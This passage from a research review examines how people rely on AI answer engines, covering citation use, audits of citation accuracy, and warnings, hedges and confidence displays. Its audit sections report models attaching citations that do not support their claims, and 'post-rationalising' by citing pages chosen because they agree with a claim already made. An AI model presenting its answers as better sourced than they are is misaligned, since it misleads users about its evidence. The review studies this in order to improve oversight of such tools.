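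The study had six participants and no significance tests, so it can only illustrate what might happen. Its numbers also fit together poorly. Combining the tables implies that when participants didn't open the source, they adopted about 99% of the answers with a mismatched source but only 62% of those with a matching one, even though they had no way of knowing which sources matched.

Right and wrong answers were equally common in the study, and either could come with a mismatched source. A participant who rejected every answer with a mismatched source would therefore have rejected right answers as often as wrong ones. An irrelevant source is a good reason to look elsewhere, because the user still lacks evidence for the answer, but it does not mean the answer is false.

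### Putting the evidence next to the answer

If few people open links, a tool could display the evidence itself. Nahar, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Catch Me if You Search*, tested this with 560 people, who rated the accuracy of nine answers from language models. Three were accurate, three contained a minor error and three a major one. For a question about swallowing chewing gum, the minor error was the claim that gum often blocks the intestines, and the major one was the claim that it wraps around your organs and makes you laugh uncontrollably.

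One group saw only the answers. A second group also saw a screenshot of the top three Google results for each question. A third group ran a Google search themselves, starting from a ready-made query they could change, and uploaded a screenshot of what they found.

Both groups with search results rated the false answers as less accurate than the first group did, so search results helped people recognise errors even when they did not have to click on anything. Only the people who searched for themselves also became better at recognising accurate answers, which they rated higher than either of the other groups did. They were also more confident in their ratings overall.

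Every question had one accurate answer and two false ones, and different people saw different versions. This makes the comparison fairer than in experiments where the false answers are to different, perhaps harder, questions. However, participants rated accuracy on a five-point scale rather than accepting or rejecting answers. The experiment also required the third group to search, so it shows how much searching helps but not how many people would choose to do it.

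Search results helped people recognise errors, and both groups that had them ended up with a lower opinion of the language models. In Kim and colleagues' experiment, sources also helped people reject errors but raised their ratings of the response.

A tool can also show users how well its sources support an answer. Łajewska and Balog (2026), in *Trust Me on This*, showed people pairs of answers and asked which they trusted more. The better answer drew on relevant passages from a collection of documents. The weaker one covered only part of the subject or came from the language model's memory, with no source. Participants then saw the same pair with accurate explanations. Depending on the question, these showed the passages behind an answer, linked each statement to its source, or named aspects of the subject the answer left out. When an answer had no source, the explanation stated this.

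People picked the better answer in 84 of 300 comparisons without explanations and in 165 with them. Links between individual statements and their sources moved people from the weaker answer to the better one in 27 of 100 comparisons, supporting passages in 23, and notes on missing information in 19. Even with explanations, people did not pick the better answer in 135 comparisons. Their comments show that they often preferred an answer because it was clearer or gave more practical advice, and some said a question of opinion didn't need sources.

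Only 21 people made the 300 comparisons, and six of them made 180. Seeing the same pair twice, with new information the second time, may also have encouraged people to change their minds. The researchers knew which answers had no sources because they had produced them that way, whereas a commercial tool would have to detect this reliably before it could warn anyone. The study does suggest that accurate information about sources can direct trust towards better answers when it differs visibly between good and bad answers, unlike bracketed numbers that look the same on every answer.

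### Why the results differ

The experiments used different kinds of sources, measured different outcomes, and gave people different reasons to look at the evidence.

| Study | Evidence that people could see | Main outcome | How often people looked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kim and colleagues | Real, relevant and mostly accurate links | Accepting or rejecting the answer | Opened a link for 26% of responses with sources |
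| Ding and colleagues | Google results or random links | Trust rating | Moved the mouse over a citation for 10% of answers with citations |
| Li and Aral | Google's own links, sometimes with one bad link | Trust and sharing ratings | About one extra click every three pages |
| Nahar and colleagues | Google results | Accuracy rating | Results already visible, or a required search |
| Łajewska and Balog | Passages, links and notes about gaps | Choice of the more trusted answer | Explanations already visible |

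Much of the apparent conflict arises because the studies measured different outcomes. Ding and colleagues, Li and Aral, and Kim and colleagues all found that citations raised trust ratings. Kim and colleagues also found that people accepted fewer wrong answers. The first two experiments did not measure whether people accepted right and wrong answers, so they cannot show whether citations increased overreliance. They do show that the mere presence of citations can raise trust, since most participants seem to have rated the answers without looking at the sources.

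The quality of the sources matters most to people who open the links, because accurate, irrelevant and broken links look much the same to everyone else. Opening an accurate source can show that an answer is wrong, while opening an irrelevant or broken link shows only that the answer lacks support.

The sources in Kim and colleagues' study were unusually useful for catching errors. The questions were about settled facts, such as the population of Brazil, so Perplexity AI found pages with correct information even when the researchers had asked it to justify a wrong answer. Sources might help less when people ask about disputed or obscure subjects. Kim and colleagues also warn that junk sources or broken links might do harm by making a response look more trustworthy.

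None of the larger experiments measured this risk directly. To do so, researchers would have to randomly attach accurate, irrelevant or invented sources to both right and wrong answers and record which answers people accept. Sohn and colleagues' pilot varied both the sources and the answers, but it had only six participants and included no invented sources.

Opening a source can even make things worse if the page contains the same error. The unreliable page behind WebGPT's answer about wishes would have had this effect.

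## How often do citations support the claim, and how often do people look?

Suppose an answer engine gives a wrong answer with a citation, and the user would otherwise believe it. The citation corrects the mistake only if three things happen:

1. The source would reveal the error, either by contradicting the answer or by failing to support it.
2. The user opens the source.
3. The user notices the problem and changes their mind.

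Let *s* be the probability that the source would reveal the error, *o* the probability that the user then opens it, and *n* the probability that a user who opens it changes their mind. The probability that the citation rescues the user is:

**s·o·n**

Suppose 1,000 users are about to accept a wrong answer, with illustrative values of 70% for *s*, 10% for *o* and 50% for *n*. For 700 of the users, the source would reveal the error. Of those, 70 open it, and 35 change their minds.

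| Change to the example | Users rescued out of 1,000 |
|---|---|
| None | 35 |
| Every source would reveal the error | 50 |
| Everyone who opens a revealing source changes their mind | 70 |
| Everyone opens the source | 350 |

With these values, getting people to look at the sources would help much more than improving the sources. But citations can also reassure people who would otherwise have rejected the answer. If citations led more than 35 such people to accept it, they would do more harm than good.

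Researchers usually measure these steps in separate studies, so multiplying the results gives only a rough estimate. For instance, people may open more sources when an answer looks odd. If odd-looking answers are more often wrong, the average rate of opening sources will understate how often people open them for wrong answers.

### Citation precision and citation recall

Most research on the first step measures citation support, which is whether a cited page backs its claim. Liu, Zhang and Liang (2023) defined two measures of it in *Evaluating Verifiability in Generative Search Engines*. Citation recall is the share of an answer's factual sentences that their citations fully support. Citation precision is the share of citations that support their sentence. A citation that supports only part of a sentence still counts towards precision if no single citation supports the whole sentence but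 its citations together do.

Here is a short invented answer about a bridge, with letters for the cited pages.

| Sentence | Cited pages | What the pages contain | Fully supported? | Citations that count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The bridge opened in 1931. | A, B | A gives the date, B is about another bridge | Yes | 1 of 2 |
| It carries trains and cars. | C, D | C mentions only the trains, D only the cars | Yes, together | 2 of 2 |
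| Engineers replaced its cables in 1988. | E | E gives the year as 1998 | No | 0 of 1 |
| It is the oldest bridge in the city. | None | | No | |

Citations fully support two of the four sentences, so recall is 50%. Three of the five citations count, so precision is 60%.

Precision is the chance that a link supports the sentence it is attached to, and recall is the share of the answer that the links can confirm. A tool could get perfect precision by citing only the sentence it had the best evidence for, or raise its recall by attaching dozens of links to every sentence. Reporting both measures reveals both tactics.

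Neither measures whether the answer is true. The bridge may really be the oldest in the city, and page A may have the wrong opening date.

### What audits have found

Liu and colleagues used these measures to audit four answer engines in early 2023. They asked each one 1,450 questions, and 34 trained workers judged the answers. Recall averaged 51.5% and precision averaged 74.5%.

| Answer engine | Citation recall | Citation precision | Rated usefulness (1–5) |
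|---|---|---|---|
| Bing Chat | 58.7% | 89.5% | 4.34 |
| NeevaAI | 67.6% | 72.0% | 4.48 |
| Perplexity | 68.7% | 72.7% | 4.56 |
| YouChat | 11.1% | 63.6% | 4.62 |

The workers rated how useful each answer seemed before they judged its citations. They gave the highest rating to YouChat, which had the worst citations, and the lowest to Bing Chat, which had the most precise ones. With only four systems this could be a coincidence, but Liu and colleagues suggest it happened because Bing Chat often copied sentences from the pages it cited. The pages supported those sentences, but the sentences didn't always answer the question. When asked what drives the evolution of society, Bing Chat copied statements about biological evolution.

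Recall was also lower on harder questions. It was 63.4% for Google searches with a short factual answer, but 44.3% for essay questions from an Oxford college's entrance exam.

More recent audits have looked at "deep research" agents, which run many searches and write a long report with citations. In *DeepTRACE*, Narayanan Venkit, Zhou and colleagues (2025) found that citation accuracy ranged from 40% to 80% across the systems they audited. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) cites higher figures from a benchmark called DRBench, in which accuracy ranged from 78% for OpenAI's Deep Research to 94% for Claude with search.

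Onweller, Lumer and colleagues (2026), in *Cited but Not Verified*, tested 14 models with three questions about each citation. Does the link work? Is the page on the same topic as the claim? Does the page support the claim? Software checked the links, and a language model judged the other two. These are the results for some of the models:

| Model | Link works | Page is on topic | Page supports the claim |
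|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 98.7% | 95.7% | 76.8% |
| GPT-5.2 | 98.3% | 92.3% | 58.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 97.2% | 83.9% | 54.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 94.1% | 80.7% | 48.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 100.0% | 93.7% | 47.7% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 99.3% | 87.4% | 38.9% |

A user who checks only that a link works and its title looks relevant will almost always be satisfied. They will notice that a source doesn't support the specific claim only if they look for that claim in it. Newer models were not consistently better. Claude Opus 4.6 did worse than Opus 4.5, and GPT-5.4 did worse than GPT-5.2.

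The cited pages also supported a smaller share of claims when the agents searched more. With a limit of two tool calls (searches and similar actions), they supported about 79% of GPT-5.4's cited claims and 80% of Claude Opus 4.6's. With a limit of 150, they supported 17% and 58%. Yet more than 92% of the links still worked and led to pages on the right topic, so a report based on more research would look just as well sourced.

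Onweller and colleagues think the models tend to mix up facts when they combine many sources. This is plausible, but their scoring may explain part of the drop. They judged each citation by itself, so if a sentence combines facts from two pages, both citations could fail. In the bridge example, pages C and D would probably both fail, and the share of supporting citations would be 20% instead of 60%. If agents that search more also write more such sentences, their scores will fall even if their reports are accurate.

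The scoring was also strict because Onweller and colleagues applied a citation at the end of a passage to all the uncited sentences before it, although the model may have meant it only for the last one. They describe using 130 questions, but every model's success rate is a multiple of one-thirtieth, which suggests that each model answered 30.

The audits used different questions and rules, and some relied on human judges while others used language models, so they can't show whether citations have improved since 2023. Still, in most of the systems they tested, a substantial share of citations did not support the claim.

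### Where unsupported citations come from

When a citation doesn't support a claim, the model may have invented the claim, or it may only have made a mistake in citing it. Some deep research systems divide the work between several agents. For example, one may search and write notes with citations, and another may turn the notes into a report. *Who is the Agent to Blame?* (2026) traces errors through three such systems and separates invented statements from citation mistakes. In a citation mistake, the agent's material supports the sentence and includes the right citations, but the agent drops them or attaches the wrong ones. In two of the systems, the main problem shifted from invented statements to citation mistakes in the later stages. In the third, invented statements were the main problem at every stage.

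A user who finds that a source doesn't support a claim should probably reject the claim if the agent invented it. But if the agent only lost track of the citation, the claim may be correct, and rejecting it would be underreliance.

### Would the source reveal the error?

The audits measure how often sources support claims in general, but the first step depends on how often sources support false claims. Suppose a tool makes 1,000 cited claims, of which 900 are true, and the sources support 80% of the true claims and 30% of the false ones.

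| | Source supports the claim | Source does not support it |
|---|---|---|
| True claims (900) | 720 | 180 |
| False claims (100) | 30 | 70 |

Citation precision is 75%, close to the average that Liu and colleagues found. A user who opened every link would have reason to doubt 70 of the 100 false claims, so *s* is 70%. But they would have the same reason to doubt 180 true claims, so only 28% of the unsupported claims are false.

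Now suppose the developer improves the citations for true claims, so that sources support 95% of those claims. The number of true claims without support drops from 180 to 45. *s* is still 70%, but 61% of the claims without support are now false, so a bad citation is a much stronger sign that a claim is false.

The developer could also raise precision by finding a page to support every false claim. Auditors would count this as an improvement, but users who opened the links would no longer find any errors. Auditors can't distinguish these two kinds of improvement unless they also check whether the claims are true.

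*Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* (Wallat, Heuss and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes correct citations, whose pages support the claim, from faithful ones, whose pages the model relied on to make it. A model may generate a claim from its training and then cite a page that happens to agree, which the paper calls post-rationalisation. In the paper's experiment, up to 57% of citations were not faithful.

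A correct but unfaithful citation could be a problem when the claim is false. Suppose one web page in ten repeats a common mistake, and the model has learned the mistake in training. If the model cited a relevant page at random, the page would avoid the mistake 90% of the time. If it looks for a page that agrees with it, it will cite one that repeats the mistake. (Wallat and colleagues' result does not show how often this happens.)

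Some errors are hard to catch because the mistake is already widespread. In an experiment described below, one question was which South American country has the most plant biodiversity after Brazil. The researchers' answer was Colombia, and the chatbot's wrong answer was Venezuela. A user who checked Wikipedia's article on "megadiverse countries" would have found Venezuela ranked above Colombia.

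### How often people open sources

In the experiments described earlier, Kim and colleagues' participants opened a source for about a quarter of the responses that included sources, and Ding and colleagues' participants hovered over a citation for about a tenth of the answers that had citations.

Ouyang and Narechania (2026) compared nine chatbots and answer engines in *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References in LLM-powered Conversational AI*. They asked 12 undergraduates to study the answers and judge their accuracy, but gave no instructions about the references. Hover and click rates were below 25% on every system. ChatGPT had the most engagement, at about 22% for hovering and 12% for clicking. Average satisfaction ratings were still mostly above 4 out of 5.

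Twelve students are too few to compare the nine systems reliably. But they had all been asked to judge accuracy, which gave them more reason to look at references than most people have, so people could easily look less often in everyday use.

Interviews help explain why people don't click. For *Beliefs and Misconceptions around Integrated Conversational AI*, Seymour, Jenkins and colleagues (2026) watched 20 students at their university use Copilot, the assistant built into Microsoft's Edge browser. The participants looked up the health effects of a cooking ingredient and planned a day out. Most of them knew that chatbots make things up, and many said they would check anything important. Yet the mere presence of citations often reassured them, especially when the answer seemed plausible. One said that opening the website wasn't worth the time if the answer already had the information they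 needed.

Seymour and colleagues suggest that students trust citations because the citations they see in academic work are usually accurate. If so, people outside universities might respond differently. The study also reports no click rates, so it can help explain why someone might not open a source, but it doesn't show how often that happens.

One participant did open a source, after asking about the drawbacks of cooking with thyme, but that was not enough to complete the third step. The participant expected the page to be reliable because of its web address and its connection to an NHS trust. They did not realise that it described a training course on talking to people in distress until the interviewer asked what the website was about. ("Thyme" was part of a mnemonic.) Even then, the participant thought Copilot's claim about bleeding and bruising sounded logical, though they began to wonder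 whether it was true.

### Who checks, and when

People can also check an answer without using its citations. In *The Decision to Verify*, Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (2026) recorded which web pages 199 people visited while they answered six multiple-choice questions. A chatbot based on GPT-4.1 suggested an answer to each question, with working links to sources, and was right half the time. Participants could ask it more questions, press a button that opened a Google search, or use any other website or chatbot.

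Checking was much more common than in the studies of clicks, but it varied widely. Of the 199 participants, 82 visited an ordinary website (not a chatbot or an AI summary) for all six questions, while 63 never visited one. Only 1% of the ordinary pages that people visited were ones the chatbot had linked to. So the people who checked mostly looked for their own evidence, and a study that recorded only clicks on citations would have missed nearly all of their checking.

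The study's design may partly explain the high rate of checking. Participants had a search button in front of them and knew the researchers were tracking the pages they visited. Most people who started the survey left when they learned they had to install tracking software, so those who stayed may not be typical.

The study also measured what predicted checking:

- People who trusted chatbots more were less likely to visit an ordinary website.
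- People were more likely to visit one when they thought the question was hard for the chatbot.
- Whether the chatbot was actually wrong made no measurable difference.

The last result is important for the second step. If people checked mostly when the chatbot was wrong, a low overall rate of checking could still catch many errors. In this experiment they seem to have checked right and wrong answers about equally often, so much of their effort went into answers that were already correct. (The researchers measured trust after the task, so finding errors may have lowered people's trust, as well as low trust leading them to check.)

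Checking did not clearly help either, as people who visited more ordinary websites were no more accurate. This may be because the researchers chose questions on which common sources conflict and drew the wrong answer options from misleading search results. Searching might help more on easier questions.

People who tended to consult other AI tools were more accurate, and Yazan and colleagues suggest consulting them to verify answers. But individuals were no more accurate on questions where they used these tools more than usual, so the difference may come from the kind of people who consult several tools rather than from the tools themselves.

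### How a friendly tone might affect the third step

Half of the participants in this experiment used a "warm" version of the chatbot, which gave the same answers with emojis and phrases such as "Amazing question!" The tone had no significant effect on whether people checked, but the odds that they agreed with a wrong answer were roughly twice as high with the warm chatbot, after adjusting for other differences.

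Warmth may leave the second step unchanged but weaken the third. Someone who finds that a website contradicts the chatbot still has to decide which to believe, and a friendly tone might make them more likely to believe the chatbot.

This evidence is fairly weak. Warmth did not significantly reduce people's accuracy when the chatbot was wrong. Its estimated effect on agreement was almost as large for right answers as for wrong ones, although only the effect for wrong answers was statistically significant. A friendly tone may make people agree more often whether the chatbot is right or wrong, which would raise overreliance without necessarily making people worse at telling right answers from wrong ones.

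### What saved conversations show

Experiments put people in unusual situations, so some researchers study records of real conversations instead. *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (Biswas and Lin, 2026) analysed 489,283 exchanges, each consisting of a chatbot's reply and the user's next message. Most of the conversations were with ChatGPT, and others were with Gemini, Grok and Perplexity. Users had either shared them publicly or agreed to let researchers collect them.

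In 368,644 of these exchanges, the chatbot made a checkable claim or recommendation, and the user responded to it. The researchers searched the chatbot's messages for appeals to outside authority, such as mentions of research or experts, and for evidence that a user could inspect.

| Feature of the reply | Share of the 368,644 replies |
|---|---|
| Language that appeals to an authority | 31.9% |
| A web address written out in the text | 1.33% |
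| A web address, a formatted link or a saved source | 1.46% |

Appeals to authority were about 24 times as common as web addresses, and replies with one were hardly more likely to contain the other. This suggests that a chatbot can often sound well sourced without linking to a source. A phrase such as "research shows" might reassure people much as a citation does, but *o* is zero because there is nothing to open.

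The true gap is smaller than these figures suggest, because the researchers' software searched for word patterns, and in a small check only 67% of the replies it flagged really appealed to an authority. Correcting for this reduces 31.9% to about 21%, or 16 times the share with web addresses. The software may also have missed some appeals to authority, which would widen the gap again.

A bigger problem is that a saved conversation doesn't fully record what the user saw. The ChatGPT and Gemini files have no separate field for sources, so a citation that appeared as a button on the screen may be missing. For example, Perplexity is an answer engine built around citations, but only 0.5% of its replies in these records contain a written web address. Its files do have fields for sources, yet 39.8% of the Perplexity replies that seemed to cite something had no saved link or source. The 1.33% figure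 therefore doesn't measure how often chatbots gave users a source.

The records don't show clicks either. Biswas and Lin could see only what people wrote next, and sorted those messages into three groups. Asking "What is your source?" counted as checking the answer, saying it was wrong counted as challenging it, and carrying on without doing either counted as "accepting" it. Users checked or challenged 28.7% of the replies.

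These data are based on users' next messages, so they don't measure how often people verify answers. A user who confirms an answer on three websites and then asks another question is recorded as accepting the answer. A user who opens a source and then leaves is missing from the data because there is no next message. Someone who asks "Are you sure?" counts as checking, although they have only asked the same chatbot again.

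The records are more useful for showing how scrutiny varies. In the most sceptical tenth of conversations with at least five of these exchanges, users checked or challenged more than 70% of the replies. These sceptical conversations were more common when people wanted technical help or information than when they wanted help with writing. This variation resembles the split Yazan and colleagues found between people who always check and people who never do, though Biswas and Lin compared conversations, not individual users.

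### Making the evidence easier to check

If opening a source takes too much effort, a tool can show the relevant passage beside the claim, as GopherCite did with quotations. Ouyang and Narechania's participants hovered over references more often than they clicked them, which suggests that people are more willing to look at evidence when it takes less work. Seven of the nine systems in their study showed some kind of preview when users hovered over a reference.

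Of the 1,000 users who are about to accept a wrong answer, 35 would be rescued if 10% looked at the evidence. If showing the passage raised that share to 50%, and nothing else changed, 175 would be rescued. But *n* might fall, because people who would not have clicked may read the passage less carefully. The tool also selects which lines to show and may leave out a sentence that contradicts the claim, which could lower *s*.

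Nahar and colleagues, Łajewska and Balog, and Si and colleagues all found some benefit from showing people evidence directly. None of their experiments compared showing a source passage beside the claim with giving an ordinary link to the same page, so they don't show how much it helps to save the user a click.

Seymour and colleagues suggest adding a button that opens the user's question in a search engine, or showing search results next to the answer. An experiment by Yazan and colleagues gives some reason for caution. The page had such a button, but nearly a third of the participants never visited an ordinary website, and those who visited more of these sites were no more accurate.

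Developers could also do some of the checking before the user sees the answer. Onweller and colleagues' software retrieves each cited page and uses a model to judge whether it supports the claim, and they recommend building similar checks into research tools. A tool could then remove a citation that fails or tell the user that it found no support. This would help people who never open a source, but it wouldn't catch an error that also appears on the cited page.

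## Do warnings, confidence displays and prompts to verify work?

Some warnings, confidence displays and prompts to verify help people reject wrong answers, but several do so partly by making people doubt right answers too. Suppose users accept 90% of a chatbot's right answers and 70% of its wrong ones. After the developer adds a warning, they accept 70% of the right answers and 50% of the wrong ones. Overreliance, the share of wrong answers that users accept, has fallen by 20 points, but discernment, the gap between the two acceptance rates, is still 20 points. The warning has made users more sceptical without helping them tell which answers are wrong.

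Extra scepticism can still be worth having if users can easily check an answer, because doubting a correct one then wastes only a minute. Users who have no way to check may reject a correct answer.

### Standing disclaimers

Many chatbots display a fixed notice that they can make mistakes. The notice requires almost no effort from users, but it can't show which answers are wrong because it looks the same beside every answer. It could help users tell correct answers from wrong ones only by prompting them to check or think harder.

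General warnings had the weakest and most mixed effects of the interventions Blanchard and colleagues reviewed. In one study, a notice that "ChatGPT can make mistakes" did not change how far medical students followed its diagnostic advice. In another, an intervention focused on sources made people more sceptical of AI in general, but did not significantly reduce the influence of specific false claims.

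Bo, Wan and Anderson (2024), in *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, compared a disclaimer with two other interventions. They recruited 400 people online, who answered two difficult LSAT logic questions and estimated how many chickpeas or jellybeans were in two jars. Participants answered each question alone, saw advice from GPT-4o, and answered again. The researchers gave them good and bad advice at random. One group saw the advice as GPT-4o wrote it, and the others saw one of these versions:

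- **Disclaimer:** the advice ended with a reminder to verify it, because the chatbot might not know the person's full situation.
- **Highlighting:** red or pink marked the words to which the model had given a low probability.
- **Implied answer:** the advice argued for an answer without stating it, or left out the last step of the calculation.

| Version | Effect on the logic questions | Effect on the jar estimates |
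|---|---|---|
| Disclaimer | People followed less wrong advice and more right advice | People moved less towards the advice, with no improvement in appropriate reliance |
| Highlighting | People rejected more wrong advice, but tended to follow less right advice | People were less likely to adopt good advice in full |
| Implied answer | People rejected more wrong advice, but tended to follow less right advice | People rejected more bad advice, but by one measure also ignored more good advice |

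On the logic questions, people followed correct advice less often, but the decreases were not statistically significant. People also took significantly longer to process the implied answer, and highlighting worsened their opinion of the advice.

The disclaimer was the only version that significantly improved Bo and colleagues' main measure, and only on the logic questions. This measure divides the rate at which people follow right advice by the rate at which they follow wrong advice. The ratio can rise simply because people become more sceptical of all advice. In the example at the start of this section, it rises from 1.29 (90/70) to 1.4 (70/50), although discernment stays the same. General scepticism does not explain the disclaimer's result, because people followed more of the right advice as well as less of the wrong advice.

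Even so, this is weak evidence that disclaimers work. There were only two logic questions, and one success among several comparisons could be due to chance. People's final accuracy did not differ significantly between the versions. Across all versions, accuracy on the logic questions rose from 36.0% before the advice to 46.1% after it. It would have reached 62.1% if people had always chosen the right answer when either they or the chatbot had it.

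Bo and colleagues also warn of alarm fatigue, in which people learn to ignore a warning they see all the time. Their participants saw the disclaimer four times, but a regular chatbot user might see it thousands of times.

More specific warnings may work better. In a study described by Blanchard and colleagues, descriptions of where an AI system tended to fail helped people detect errors and rely on the system more appropriately in three kinds of task. For example, a fact-checking tool might carry a warning that it often makes mistakes about events from the past week. Users could then check only those claims, but the developer would first have to find out where the tool fails.

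### Hedges such as "I'm not sure, but"

A chatbot can also express doubt about a particular answer in words. Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024) tested this with 404 people in *I'm Not Sure, But*. Each person answered eight yes-or-no medical questions, and most saw answers from a fictional AI search engine, which got four of the eight right. Participants could open its links or search the web themselves.

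Two of the groups saw AI answers, half of which began with a hedge. The hedges were in the first person for one group, such as "I'm not sure, but it seems", and impersonal for the other, such as "It's not clear, but it seems". A third group saw answers without hedges, and a fourth had no AI.

| | No hedges | First-person hedges | Impersonal hedges | No AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreed with the AI's answer | 80.9% | 74.8% | 77.6% | 58.4% |
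| Answered correctly | 63.9% | 72.8% | 67.9% | 74.2% |
| Minutes per question | 2.13 | 2.10 | 2.03 | 1.57 |
| Wanted to use the system (1–5) | 3.25 | 2.91 | 3.36 | Not asked |

(People without the AI never saw its answers, so their "agreement" shows how often they reached the same answer by themselves.)

First-person hedges significantly reduced agreement with the AI and raised accuracy. Impersonal hedges had smaller effects in the same direction, but these were not significant. People without AI were the most accurate, which is less surprising because the AI was wrong half the time.

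An exploratory analysis separates the AI's right answers from its wrong ones.

| What people saw | Correct when the AI was right | Correct when the AI was wrong | Discernment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group without hedges | 88.5% | 33.0% | 21.5 points |
| First-person group, answer without a hedge | 92.2% | 43.6% | 35.8 points |
| First-person group, answer with a hedge | 89.2% | 52.0% | 41.2 points |
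| Impersonal group, answer without a hedge | 94.8% | 32.8% | 27.6 points |
| Impersonal group, answer with a hedge | 83.1% | 48.0% | 31.1 points |

Within each group, people accepted hedged answers less often, and the drop was larger for wrong answers than for right ones. Discernment therefore rose by about 5 points with first-person hedges and 4 points with impersonal ones.

The researchers placed the hedges at random, so a hedge gave people no information about which answers were wrong. Instead, the hedges seem to have prompted people to check. In the first-person group, people reported doing their own web search for 34% of the answers with a hedge, compared with 23% of those without one. Those who checked could keep the right answers and reject some of the wrong ones. If they had been unable to check, random hedges would probably have lowered acceptance of both right and wrong answers.

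Random hedges would do more harm than good on a very accurate tool. The earlier formula for break-even accuracy, b/(a + b), still applies when a feature lowers both acceptance rates, but the feature then helps only if the tool's accuracy is below the threshold. First-person hedges lowered acceptance of right answers by 3.0 points and of wrong answers by 8.4, which gives a threshold of about 74%, compared with about 57% for impersonal hedges. If the tool were right 95% of the time and people responded the same way, adding a first-person hedge to every answer would make them about 2 points less accurate. A developer of such a tool would need to hedge mainly the answers that are likely to be wrong.

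People who saw first-person hedges were also less keen to use the system, although they did not rate it as significantly less trustworthy.

### Colours that mark uncertain numbers

Colour can draw attention to the part of an answer that may be wrong. Spatharioti, Rothschild and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Effects of LLM-based Search on Decision Making*, after a first experiment showed how easily a language model could mislead people shopping for a car.

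In that first experiment, 90 people compared pairs of SUVs and chose the one with more cargo space for its length. Some used a traditional search engine, and others used a search tool based on GPT-3.5. The last comparison involved a Toyota 4Runner. GPT-3.5 tended to get the 4Runner's cargo space wrong because it confused the figure with the seats up and the figure with the seats down.

| | Search engine | Language model |
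|---|---|---|
| Correct on the four easy comparisons | 92.3% | 95.3% |
| Correct on the hard comparison | 93% | 47% |
| Average time per comparison | 3.4 minutes | 1.6 minutes |
| Rating of the experience (1–5) | 3.10 | 4.41 |

People rated the two tools as about equally reliable, so those who received wrong figures from the model had probably not noticed.

In the second experiment, 120 people used a tool based on an older model, GPT-3, for two easy comparisons and one hard one. The researchers chose GPT-3 because its output can include the probability it gave to each token (a word or part of a word). For one group, the tool marked a measurement in red if the model had given it a probability of 50% or less, and in green otherwise. A second group saw only the red marks, and a third saw no colours.

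| | No colours | Red and green | Red only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct on the hard comparison | 26% | 58% | 53% |
| Rating of reliability (1–5) | 4.1 | 4.0 | 3.8 |
| Rating of the experience (1–5) | 4.2 | 3.7 | 3.9 |

Both kinds of colouring at least doubled accuracy on the hard comparison. Accuracy on the easy comparisons was high in all three groups, so there is no sign that the colours made people reject right answers. Ratings were lower, but not by a statistically significant amount, and people spent some extra time checking.

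People's searches suggest that the colours helped by leading them to check mainly the wrong answers, which general scepticism would not do. Many participants began by asking the tool for the whole comparison at once. Among those who saw colours, 15 out of 31 asked a useful follow-up question when the first answer was wrong, and 5 out of 24 did so when it was right. Among those who saw no colours, only 2 out of 19 did so in either case.

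However, the experiment's design favoured the colours. Spatharioti and colleagues gave the model the correct measurements for every search except the first one in the hard comparison. The red marks therefore tended to appear on real errors, and anyone who asked again was likely to get the right figures, whereas a real tool might repeat its mistake. The experiment also included only one hard comparison, so the results may depend on that question.

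This may help explain why highlighting did less well in Bo and colleagues' experiment. A user who sees a red number in a table of car dimensions knows what to look up. But a model may give a word in an argument a low probability only because another word would have fit as well, such as "vehicle" instead of "car". A reader who takes the colour as a sign that the argument is weak at that point will check the wrong part. Uncertainty highlighting can also lower trust whether the model's confidence is high or low, as Li and Aral found.

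### What people think "confidence" means

In *When Should I Trust This?*, Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026) examined labels that apply to a whole answer. They interviewed eight AI users, surveyed 1,000 more, and ran an experiment with 5,151 participants.

All eight interviewees wanted to know how confident a chatbot was, but they disagreed about what a confidence score meant. Some took "85% confident" as the probability that the answer was right. Others took it as the share of the answer that was accurate, or as how closely the answer matched its source. One thought high confidence meant the chatbot had already double-checked the answer, so users didn't need to check it again. Several switched between meanings during the same interview.

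In the experiment, each participant saw a screenshot of a chatbot answering a question about caring for a snake plant, a physics problem or the dose of a blood pressure drug. The answer was either right or wrong. Most participants also saw an indicator of high or low confidence, which was a label, a percentage (85% or 30%) or a sentence about whether sources agreed. The others saw only icons for sources, or no indicator. Participants rated the answer before learning whether it was right.

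| Answers with a confidence indicator | Average accuracy rating (1–5) |
|---|---|
| Right answers | 3.77 |
| Wrong answers | 3.62 |
| High confidence | 3.77 |
| Low confidence | 3.62 |

An indicator of high confidence raised accuracy ratings about as much as the answer being right did. Its effect did not differ significantly between right and wrong answers, so it made wrong answers look more accurate too. All of these differences were small, and ratings with an indicator were often no different from ratings without one.

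Participants who learned that an answer was wrong lost trust in the chatbot, and they lost more if it had appeared confident. This could discourage developers from making chatbots appear too confident, but only if users find out about the errors.

The experiment is a limited test of protection because people rated a single screenshot and did not have to act on it. Warren and colleagues therefore measured perceptions, not reliance. A low-confidence label might do more for someone who is about to take the drug and can look up the dose.

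### Why calibration matters

A confidence display is well calibrated if its scores match how often the answers are right. For example, 95% of the answers it marks as 95% certain should be right.

Suppose a tool answers 100 yes-or-no questions and gets 80 right. Its users know nothing about the subject. They accept 90% of answers shown without a confidence score, 90% of those marked "95%", and 40% of those marked "20%". The tool marks 80 answers "95%" and the other 20 "20%". If the scores are well calibrated, 76 of the 80 answers marked "95%" are right, and 4 of the 20 marked "20%" are right. In the badly calibrated version, the scores are unrelated to accuracy, so 80% of the answers in each group are right.

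| Out of 100 answers | No display | Well calibrated | Badly calibrated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right answers accepted (of 80) | 72 | 70 | 64 |
| Wrong answers accepted (of 20) | 18 | 10 | 16 |
| Correct decisions | 74 | 80 | 68 |
| Discernment | 0 points | 37.5 points | 0 points |

The well-calibrated display nearly halves the number of wrong answers that users accept, and they accept only two fewer right ones. With the badly calibrated display, they accept two fewer wrong answers but also eight fewer right ones.

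Well-calibrated confidence scores help users spot errors only if the scores also differ between right and wrong answers. If a tool got 80 of 100 answers right and marked every answer "80%", its scores would be perfectly calibrated, but users would not know which 20 to reject.

Kim and colleagues cite research showing that language models tend to be overconfident and that the doubt and certainty they express in words are poorly calibrated. Token probabilities are available for some models, but Spatharioti and colleagues caution that these do not necessarily match how often the model is right, and that training on human preferences can make the match worse.

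### Making people think before they accept

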